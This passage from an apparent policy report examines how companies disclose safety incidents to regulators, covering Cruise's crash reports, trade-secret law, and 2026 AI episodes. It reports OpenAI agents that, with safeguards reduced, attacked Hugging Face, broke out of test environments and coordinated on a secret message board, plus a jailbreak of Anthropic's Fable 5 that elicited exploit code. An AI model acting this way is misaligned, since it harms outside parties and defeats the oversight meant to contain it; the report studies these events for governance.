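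The omission is harder to excuse in the written reports, which didn't depend on an internet connection. NHTSA's form required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The first report was due within a day, and the paralegal who drafted it did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. His superiors changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed whether to add the dragging. The company required approval from two people, one of whom was a lawyer who had talked about the dragging in a meeting that morning. For the second report, due within ten days, the paralegal asked colleagues for news, misread a reply about the pedestrian's medical condition, and wrote that there were "no updates". Only the third report, on 3 November, included the dragging, after GM had pressed for it. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits.

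NHTSA received the complete video from Cruise on the afternoon of 3 October, about two and a half hours after their meeting. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise. So Cruise supplied the evidence that its written report was incomplete, which makes a cover-up seem less likely.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what a regulated company owes the government. It found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead. That finding deserves some caution because the lawyers did not interview the officials. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also pointed out that the firm represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

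Incomplete reporting also appears to have been a habit at Cruise. After the suspension, one of its lawyers wrote in a draft explanation for staff that the first report had followed "our usual practice" of notifying NHTSA that a crash had occurred. According to the NHTSA settlement, Cruise later reviewed its earlier reports and amended four others to add details about what its driving system had done.

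| Authority | What it imposed | When |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspension of Cruise's permits for driverless cars | October 2023 |
| CPUC | $112,500 penalty and a duty to share collision reports; passenger permit stayed suspended | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty, a plan to correct its reporting, and two years of closer oversight | 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine and three years under a deferred prosecution agreement | November 2024 |

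The CPUC fined Cruise the legal maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to a CPUC ruling. The commission gave no date for restoring Cruise's passenger permit, according to NBC Bay Area.

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, but the suspension did Cruise far more damage. Cruise stopped its cars across the country and cut its workforce. Its chief executive left, and so did nine other people, some of them senior, whose departures Cruise linked to its response to the accident. The omission was only one cause of the suspension, since the DMV also cited the danger of the car's behavior. But officials told Cruise that it had misled them, and a contact in the governor's office said the DMV was furious that it hadn't seen the whole video.

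In the last settlement, Cruise accepted responsibility for filing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Ten months earlier, Cruise's own lawyers had concluded that such intent was not established. The difference may be partly because the criminal charge concerned the written report, while much of the lawyers' argument about good faith rested on the attempts to play the video. A company may also admit to a charge to avoid a trial. Still, the formal admission should count for more than the conclusion of a law firm that Cruise and GM were paying.

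### What OpenAI told the public in July and in August

OpenAI had much less time to prepare its first account of the Hugging Face attack, which it published on 21 July 2026, one day after working out that its agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

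OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident disclosed the main embarrassment, but under a mild title. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident*, reported the next day that OpenAI had named the models involved and admitted that their usual safeguards were off. Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident", according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI (2026) titled its page "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which left out that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

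Other AI executives soon demanded more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "dodged questions" at a press event on 23 July by saying that the investigation was ongoing. Fortune also noted that at the end of the month, Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own page. OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report, so it shared some of what it knew before its own report was ready.

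That 37-page report came out on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organization, published a 91-page analysis the same day.

| Fact | When OpenAI made it public | What it knew in July |
|---|---|---|
| Its models attacked Hugging Face with safeguards reduced | 21 July | Known and reported |
| The agents coordinated on a secret message board | 5 August, in a conference talk | Unclear |
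| The agents also got into other outside systems | By 26 August | Still being checked on 29 July |
| An internal-only research model mainly drove the attack | By 26 August | It knew which models were in the test, but perhaps not which one led |
| The behavior behind the attack had emerged by May | By 26 August | One team had seen a sign of it; who else knew is unclear |

The most damaging fact is that the behavior behind the attack formed in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's admission that it missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) adds that OpenAI called the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security. A reader in July could have taken the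 attack for a single test that went wrong, but by late August it looked like the result of a problem that had been growing in OpenAI's research systems for more than two months.

OpenAI therefore had relevant information in July that it did not publish until later. The people who wrote the first account may not have known it, because nobody had escalated what one team noticed in May, and a day is not long to search a large company for forgotten warnings. Similarly, the paralegal at Cruise wrote a report without a fact that more than 100 of his colleagues knew.

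The outside analysis does little to settle this. Fortune reported, under a headline about "what OpenAI left out", that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excludes May and June, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own word for the most awkward part of the story. A narrow period was reasonable for a review that had to be finished in weeks. Whatever its motive, OpenAI influenced what research took place by setting the scope, which is what Ezell and Bucknall mean by information generation.

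Some of the August wording is reassuring without being false. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's models took "misaligned" actions and compromised the company's own research infrastructure. However, a heading in the technical report states that the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is useful for customers to know but less reassuring to a regulator worried about internal use, because those guardrails were not protecting the research environment where the attack began.

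### The Commission asks for more

In October, the European Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered their voluntary accounts insufficient. The questions cover both the attacks and how well each company was monitoring its models beforehand, which OpenAI's first account described in the least detail.

When last reported, the Commission had only requested information and had found no breach, though Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the matter an investigation. The Commission's dissatisfaction is weak evidence of shading, because a company that volunteers an account decides what to cover and may leave out its monitoring practices because nobody has asked about them. The answers to the formal requests will be more revealing, since a gap in them would be a failure to answer a direct question.

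### What developers publish least

Officials can check a developer's claims more easily if the developer routinely publishes how it builds and tests its models. Most developers publish little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

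Part of the decline may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But most companies in both editions also scored lower. Anthropic lost 5 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies stopped publishing certain information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

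Companies publish least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Training data and computing power are obvious commercial secrets. Information about use and its effects matters more for safety reporting, because it would help an outsider judge whether an incident was a rare accident or part of a pattern.

Developers publish many test results, but usually with too little detail about the method for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. An outsider who sees one good score cannot tell whether it was the only result or the best of five.

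The index measures what companies publish, and governments may receive more in private. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a high one.

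### Telling shading from honest uncertainty

An incomplete first report is not evidence of shading on its own, because investigators often find more damage as they work. Hugging Face also had to revise its account of the July attack. On 16 July it reported access to limited internal datasets and credentials, and by 27 July it had added findings about customer content. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that the account changed because the evidence did.

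A first report can be judged partly by whether it admits its limits. Hugging Face said in its first notice that it was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. Cruise said in its second report that there were no updates, when many of its employees knew of a major one. Dubach advises reading such statements narrowly, because "no bulk extraction appeared in the reviewed logs" does not mean that nothing was taken. That wording could be careful or evasive, depending on whether the report also identifies the logs that nobody has reviewed.

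Precise questions make omissions easier to spot. Because NHTSA's form required post-crash details, anyone who had seen the video could tell that Cruise's answer was incomplete. California's frontier AI law requires little more than a date and a short summary, which gives officials no comparable standard for judging whether a report is complete. Officials can also find omissions by comparing what a company told different agencies. Cruise confirmed the dragging to San Francisco's fire and police officials on the same day it sent NHTSA a report that omitted it, and the DMV said it first learned of the dragging from another agency.

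The best evidence that a company knew what its report left out is an internal document written before the report. The Cruise engineer's 3:45 a.m. message shows that the company had the missing fact almost 11 hours before it filed. Outsiders seldom see such messages, and Cruise released its own only after it had lost its permits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues more broadly that AI development is so opaque that it is "difficult or impossible" to check developers' safety claims.

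Sometimes no document could show whether a report was shaded. If engineers never ran the test or never wrote down what they feared, there is no recorded belief to compare with the report. Knowledge may also be spread among people who never spoke to one another, so that the company as a whole knew something that the people who wrote the report did not. OpenAI's account of 21 July was shaded if the people who wrote it had heard about the warning signs in May and chose to leave them out. If nobody had told them, the account was honest but still made the problem look smaller than it was.

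## What happens to trade secrets once a government holds them

A full report contains technical details that a developer's rivals would want, so a company may leave some out even when it has nothing embarrassing to hide. After sending the report, the company depends on the government to keep it confidential. Rivals could get these details if officials release the report under a public records law, if the government chooses to publish it, or if someone steals or leaks it.

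### How much can count as a trade secret

Almost any information can meet the legal test for a trade secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) includes AI companies' algorithms, model weights, training data, computing power, research ideas, business strategies and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer has reached a particular capability could qualify, if the company keeps it secret and would lose a competitive advantage by revealing it.

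Secrecy about capabilities matters most for safety reporting, because a developer can't report a dangerous capability without revealing that it exists. Suppose a developer tells officials that an unreleased model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. Even if the report contains no code or training method, a rival who read it would learn that such a capability is achievable and might move researchers onto it. In its first account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed to every competitor that it had an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-5.6 Sol.

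However, a company has a weaker trade secret claim over a bare fact than over a method. Hattingh (2026) notes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific details, such as a recipe or manufacturing instructions, than for general information that reveals less. A capability also stops being secret when the company releases the model or publicizes the result, which may be only months later.

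California's short incident reports need not describe a developer's technical methods. They must give only the date, a summary, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Answering formal requests puts trade secrets at greater risk. The European Commission's October questions covered security and monitoring, and detailed answers would be useful to thieves as well as competitors.

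### Release under the Freedom of Information Act

When someone requests a federal agency's records, Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets the agency withhold trade secrets and other "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information it received from a company. Much of the litigation has been about the word "confidential", because companies send the government a lot of sensitive information that isn't a trade secret.

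For decades, an agency's power to keep a company's confidential information from the public depended on whether the company had a choice about supplying it. In the leading case, *Critical Mass* (1992), a campaign group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for safety reports on events at power plants. A nonprofit organization set up by nuclear power companies had given the agency the reports on condition that it did not release them. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency may withhold information that a company supplied voluntarily if the company would not customarily release it to the public. If the government had compelled the company to supply the information, the agency had to meet a harder test, usually by showing that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

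The court reasoned that a company can stop volunteering information if the government releases it, but cannot ignore a legal duty to provide it. Under this distinction, test results that an AI developer shared voluntarily would have had stronger protection than an incident report it had to file. The distinction also depended on compelled reports keeping their quality when companies expect publication, but a company that must report can still shade what it writes.

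The Supreme Court made the distinction much less important in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. As Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* explains, the Court held that information is confidential when it is "customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it "under an assurance of privacy". Companies no longer had to prove substantial competitive harm, though a 2016 amendment to the act still requires agencies to foresee some harm from release before withholding information.

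The Court left open whether information remains confidential if the government never promised to keep it private. A developer would be wise to get that promise before it sends anything. Waiting for that promise is hard to reconcile with the Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate disclosure, which came before its officials had settled the reporting protocols. If those protocols promise confidentiality, they will remove some of the doubt.

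Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act can protect safety documents even after a disaster. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), a passenger group sought documents about the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service after two crashes. It argued that Boeing and the aviation agency had promised transparency. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the appeals court found that such broad promises did not amount to a statement that the agency would release confidential information. A 1987 executive order also normally requires agencies to warn a company before releasing commercially sensitive records, so a developer would have time to object or sue.

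A separate statute, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal staff to disclose trade secrets unless the law authorizes it. Baker Botts warns that a new AI transparency law could authorize such disclosures. Under existing statutes, the National Transportation Safety Board may release accident data that include trade secrets, but the Food and Drug Administration may not reveal how companies make their drugs. Congress has not passed a law that sets the rule for AI incident reports.

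### The promises in the AI laws

The state laws protect developers' disclosures more firmly against public records requests. California exempts critical safety incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from its Public Records Act. New York exempts the first two from its records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois amended its Freedom of Information Act to exempt "specified information" related to SB 315, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Under these exemptions, developers don't have to argue in response to each request that a passage in an incident report is a trade secret.

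The confidentiality promises are looser for sharing within government. California's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services may send an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but first "shall strongly consider any risks related to trade secrets", as well as risks to security and public safety. New York's law also allows officials to pass reports on, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, but its office "may consider, at its discretion," the same kinds of risk. A New York official could therefore forward a report without considering trade secrets at all. California requires officials to consider them but still lets them forward the report, and neither state's clause gives the developer a veto.

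Once a federal agency receives a copy, it becomes a federal record, and the state's exemption may not cover it. The developer would then rely on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, and a court might have to decide whether a state's promise of privacy counts as the "assurance" the Supreme Court meant.

California protects assessments of internal use more tightly. Its emergency office must let only staff with "a specific need to know" see them. The clause on forwarding reports does not mention these assessments, which helps explain Arnold and Llerena's complaint that officials cannot share them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments public. Developers' interest in secrecy prevailed when legislators replaced publication with confidential summaries, a change described in a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

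Two of the states will also publish summaries of the incident reports they receive. From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual report that anonymizes and aggregates the information and omits anything that would compromise a trade secret. New York's reports start a year later. Anonymizing may not offer much protection, because only a few companies train models of this size. If California's office reported one loss-of-control incident in a year, competitors could probably guess whose it was.

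Article 78 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed of the four. It requires authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain and to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data that are "strictly necessary", and must secure what they collect and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Unlike a records exemption, the limits on collection and storage would reduce the damage from a theft.

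European protection against records requests is weaker. EU institutions can refuse to release a document if its release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing it. In 2020 the EU's highest court upheld a decision to release a partly redacted clinical study report from the drug company PTC Therapeutics, over its objections. The company had not explained concretely how releasing the unredacted passages would harm it. An AI developer that marks a whole report as secret without giving reasons could lose in the same way.

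### When a government publishes on purpose

A legislature can also decide to make companies' submissions public. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) established how the clause applies to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get its pesticides registered. Congress then allowed the agency to publish some of the data and to use them when it considered rivals' applications. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. It then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the agency would keep them secret, and the answer depended on when the company had submitted the data:

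- Before 1972, the pesticide law promised no confidentiality. Monsanto could not count on secrecy, so publication would take nothing from it.
- From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to protect data that the company had marked as trade secrets. Publishing these would be a taking.
- After 1978, the law said openly that the agency might publish. Monsanto still chose to submit data in exchange for permission to sell, and the Court wrote that such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking".

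The Court left the law in force and told Monsanto to seek compensation for any taking, although Hattingh says the Court struck down part of it. A developer that won on the same grounds might therefore be paid for its secret but still be unable to stop its publication.

Monsanto's case suggests that developers reporting under today's state laws are fairly well protected if a state later decides to publish their reports. California has promised to keep their incident reports from the public, so publishing an old report could be a taking if it actually contained a trade secret. The legislature could still announce that it will publish future reports, as Congress did in 1978.

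A company can sometimes win even if the government never explicitly promised secrecy. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients where doing so "could reduce risks to public health". Hattingh explains that, in the court's view, tobacco companies could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients to themselves. AI companies have no comparable history, but they may acquire one if every new transparency law exempts their trade secrets.

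A more recent case from Oregon supports the opposite conclusion. Since 2018 the state has required drugmakers to report on their costs and prices. It posts the reports online and may include trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The drugmakers' trade association, PhRMA, sued, and a district judge agreed that publishing trade secrets this way would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit overturned that decision in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), rejecting the association's general challenge to the public-interest power. Even the judge who dissented on free speech agreed on this point. He thought Oregon's long-standing exception made it unreasonable to expect absolute protection.

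This leaves room for a company to sue if the state publishes that company's secrets, but PhRMA (2026) argues in its petition to the Supreme Court that the ruling would prevent drugmakers from ever bringing a takings claim. In June, the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026). One of the questions listed in SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have any reasonable expectation of secrecy. Frontier AI developers might soon fit that description, so a decision could affect them even though the case concerns drug prices.

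### xAI's case against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought the first big test of these principles in the AI industry. It sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law covers such things as where the data came from, roughly how much there was and whether it included personal information. Unlike SB 53, it has no exemption for trade secrets. Under AB 2013 the company itself publishes the information, so the case is about compelled publication and only indirectly about confidential reports to officials.

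xAI made two takings claims. It argued first that the law simply appropriates its property, as a government does when it builds a road across someone's land. Hattingh knows of no case in which that argument has succeeded for trade secrets, and he doubts that xAI will be the first to win with it. A company can disclose that it filters its data, for example, without revealing the technique that makes its filtering unusually good.

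The company's other, more conventional claim is that the law interferes with its property so heavily that it amounts to a taking. Courts judge such claims by weighing the economic damage, the character and purpose of the government's action, and the owner's reasonable expectations. Hattingh thinks xAI's case is weak on expectations, because it was investing in a new industry that anyone could have expected governments to regulate. He is more sympathetic to xAI on the law's purpose, because the public's need to know about training data is less obvious than its need to know what is in food, and disclosure to regulators alone might satisfy part of it.

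xAI did explain how a rival might benefit. If OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset that it lacked, the company argued, OpenAI would "almost certainly acquire that dataset". This is plausible as far as it goes, but it does not identify a dataset or show that a high-level summary would reveal one. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their own summaries, which suggests that they did not expect ruinous harm, although they may have had less to lose or have written more vaguely.

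In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. He found that xAI had not shown at that stage that it was likely to win (Brittain 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). He accepted that the company faced a credible threat of enforcement and could sue (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*), but he criticized its "frequent abstractions and hypotheticals" (SoylentNews, *Musk can't convince judge public doesn't care about where AI training data*).

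xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the appeals judges seemed skeptical at the hearing on 18 November and cited recent rulings that had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

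The March ruling is preliminary and depends partly on how little xAI told the court. Any company in its position has to describe a secret in enough detail to prove its value without giving it away. Courts can hear such evidence under seal, so a developer with a specific secret could make a stronger case than xAI did.

### Theft and leaks

A confidentiality clause does little to protect trade secrets if the agency holding them cannot secure its computers. Hackers have broken into several regulators that held sensitive company information, and the known consequences varied from case to case.

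In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. The intruders had accessed documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the stolen material appeared online the following month, and the agency said that some of the correspondence had been altered in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. The leak looks more like an attempt to discredit the vaccines than to copy them, and there is no public evidence that another manufacturer benefited.

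In 2016 hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' earnings reports before they were published. The commission later accused the hackers and a group of traders of making more than $4 million by using the reports to trade stocks. The companies' competitors are not known to have gained anything.

In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, disclosed that intruders had read its staff's emails, some of which contained sensitive information about the banks' finances. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly responded by limiting what they sent the agency electronically. This is direct evidence that a breach can make companies less open with a regulator, even if no rival sees the stolen files.

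These cases leave a gap for AI, because the most likely thief would be a foreign intelligence service helping companies in its own country. Such a service would want to keep the theft secret, so a developer might never learn why a rival had caught up. Thieves can also steal from the developer directly, as the hacker who took details of OpenAI's designs in 2023 did, but a government copy gives them another target. The added risk depends on what the copy contains, and a short incident report would be much less useful to a thief than the company's own files.

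### How often secrets have reached a rival

Nobody appears to have counted how often confidential reports to governments have reached competitors. The Oregon case provides one of the few useful figures. According to the district court's opinion in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, drugmakers had filed 1,112 reports containing 4,865 trade-secret claims by May 2020. The state had published none of the information they claimed. It had still never used its public-interest power when the appeals court ruled in 2025, according to the court's summary in the appendix to PhRMA's petition.

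So a government with an express power to publish secrets did not use it for years. This may be partly because the association sued early, which would make any agency cautious. Drug prices are also a different kind of secret from AI capabilities, and officials might act faster if they thought lives were at stake. Even so, the record gives developers little reason to expect a regulator to casually publish what they mark as secret.

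The fear is better founded for information that is embarrassing but not technical. The Medicare emails that Australia tabled in parliament damaged OpenAI's reputation, but nothing in their reported contents would help a competitor build a model. A developer may sincerely say it is worried about trade secrets when much of the harm it expects is bad publicity. Trade-secret law does not protect a company from bad publicity unless the embarrassing fact also has commercial value as a secret.

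### When secrecy claims come too easily

Hattingh has the opposite worry, that developers will find it too easy to call safety information a trade secret. In September 2025 he wrote about bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan that required developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks but let them remove trade secrets first. If a developer invented an efficient way to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a competitor could copy it after hearing the basic idea, the developer could lawfully black out the whole description. The public could not then judge whether the test was any good.

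A company might also redact information that is only arguably a trade secret because it would rather not discuss it. Courts usually decide whether something qualifies only when somebody sues, and until then the company's own opinion stands. Oregon, for example, had not made a final decision on any of the PhRMA members' claims by August 2020, although thousands of claims had kept information off the state's website.

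California's final law allows developers to make only "necessary" redactions, which they must describe and justify as far as they can, and requires them to keep the full text for five years. It also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban might cover a redaction that left readers with a false impression. But the redaction clause includes no procedure for officials to contest a claim. Illinois requires annual independent audits, though developers publish the audit reports in redacted form, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. When Hattingh read the draft, he doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputes over trade secrets.

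He proposes a public-interest override that would bar developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact on other grounds, such as national security, and lawmakers could explicitly exempt model weights. Developers would send their redactions and reasons to the state attorney general. If the attorney general objected, the developer could argue its case or offer another way to convey the information, and would then publish a revised version.

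Hattingh wants lawmakers to add the override early because of the *Monsanto* ruling. If the first AI laws protect every trade secret without qualification, developers can later argue that they invested in reliance on that protection, which will make a stricter law easier to challenge as a taking. A warning from the start would make that reliance unreasonable.

Judging by the lawsuits from xAI and PhRMA, developers would probably reply that disclosure destroys a trade secret permanently, even if the company later wins its argument. "The public interest" is also a broad phrase, and PhRMA objects that Oregon's version lets officials publish whenever they think fit. A developer deciding how much to spend on a new safety test would have to guess whether a future attorney general will make it share the method with competitors. If it expected to have to share, it might invest less in the test or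 avoid writing down how the test works.

Hattingh's procedure partly answers this objection, because the company would get a hearing before publication and could suggest different wording. His clause is also narrower than Oregon's, since it covers only information the public needs to understand catastrophic risk. The remaining uncertainty is more acceptable for published safety plans than for confidential incident reports, because a redaction in a published plan leaves the public with nothing to examine. An incident report reaches the officials who can act on it whether or not anyone else sees it, and a threat to publish it later would give its author another reason to keep it short.

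## Whether disclosure brings restrictions or government control

A government that keeps a company's report secret can still act on it by restricting a model or even taking control of the company. The US government took three unusual steps against American AI developers in the first half of 2026, but only one clearly followed from something the developer had disclosed.

| Episode | What the government had learned | From whom | What it did | How long it lasted |
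|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract, February | Anthropic would not allow two military uses of its models | Anthropic, in contract talks | Told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk" | Still in court in June |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon and, by one account, at least five other companies | Imposed export controls | 18 days |
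| GPT-5.6, June | The abilities of an unreleased model | OpenAI | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch to about 20 approved partners | About 12 days |

### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations, for finding and fixing software flaws.

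Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

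At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model, in the United States or abroad. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for ignoring it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for every customer worldwide.

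The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. Officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

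### How serious the weakness was

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that the jailbreak unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more restricted model. If so, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have used abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release.

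Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night of the order. The company said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and it doubted that any developer could prevent narrow ones.

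When the dispute ended, Anthropic gave more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, it found that several less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

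These were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a great deal of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

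The public evidence better supports Anthropic's description of this jailbreak, but officials may have had other evidence. Financial Express cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the same method. Semafor could not establish why they suspected this, and Anthropic said nobody at the White House had raised it.

Another, simpler cause of the disagreement was that developers and officials had no common scale for judging a jailbreak, so a developer could sincerely call a finding minor while an official called it a threat to national security. That official would then have thought the developer was shading its disclosure. Anthropic has since proposed to score jailbreaks on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could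 discover them. One source quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* thought such a scale might have prevented the export controls.

### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

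By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic adds that the Commerce Department's testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the center did agree, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency order issued because the old safeguards had failed.

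The settlement also changed what Anthropic must tell the government. According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with officials on standards for releases, and inform them of malicious activity. Anthropic also publicly promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and give it earlier access to its most capable models.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic has a strong reason not to hide a serious jailbreak, because concealment could bring the controls back. But reporting one could also bring them back, because the letter doesn't rule out treating it as a change in circumstances.

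### Who told the government

Amazon is the company most clearly linked to the warning. Anthropic confirmed that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon report. According to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jassy was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns. Axios counted at least five other companies that called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

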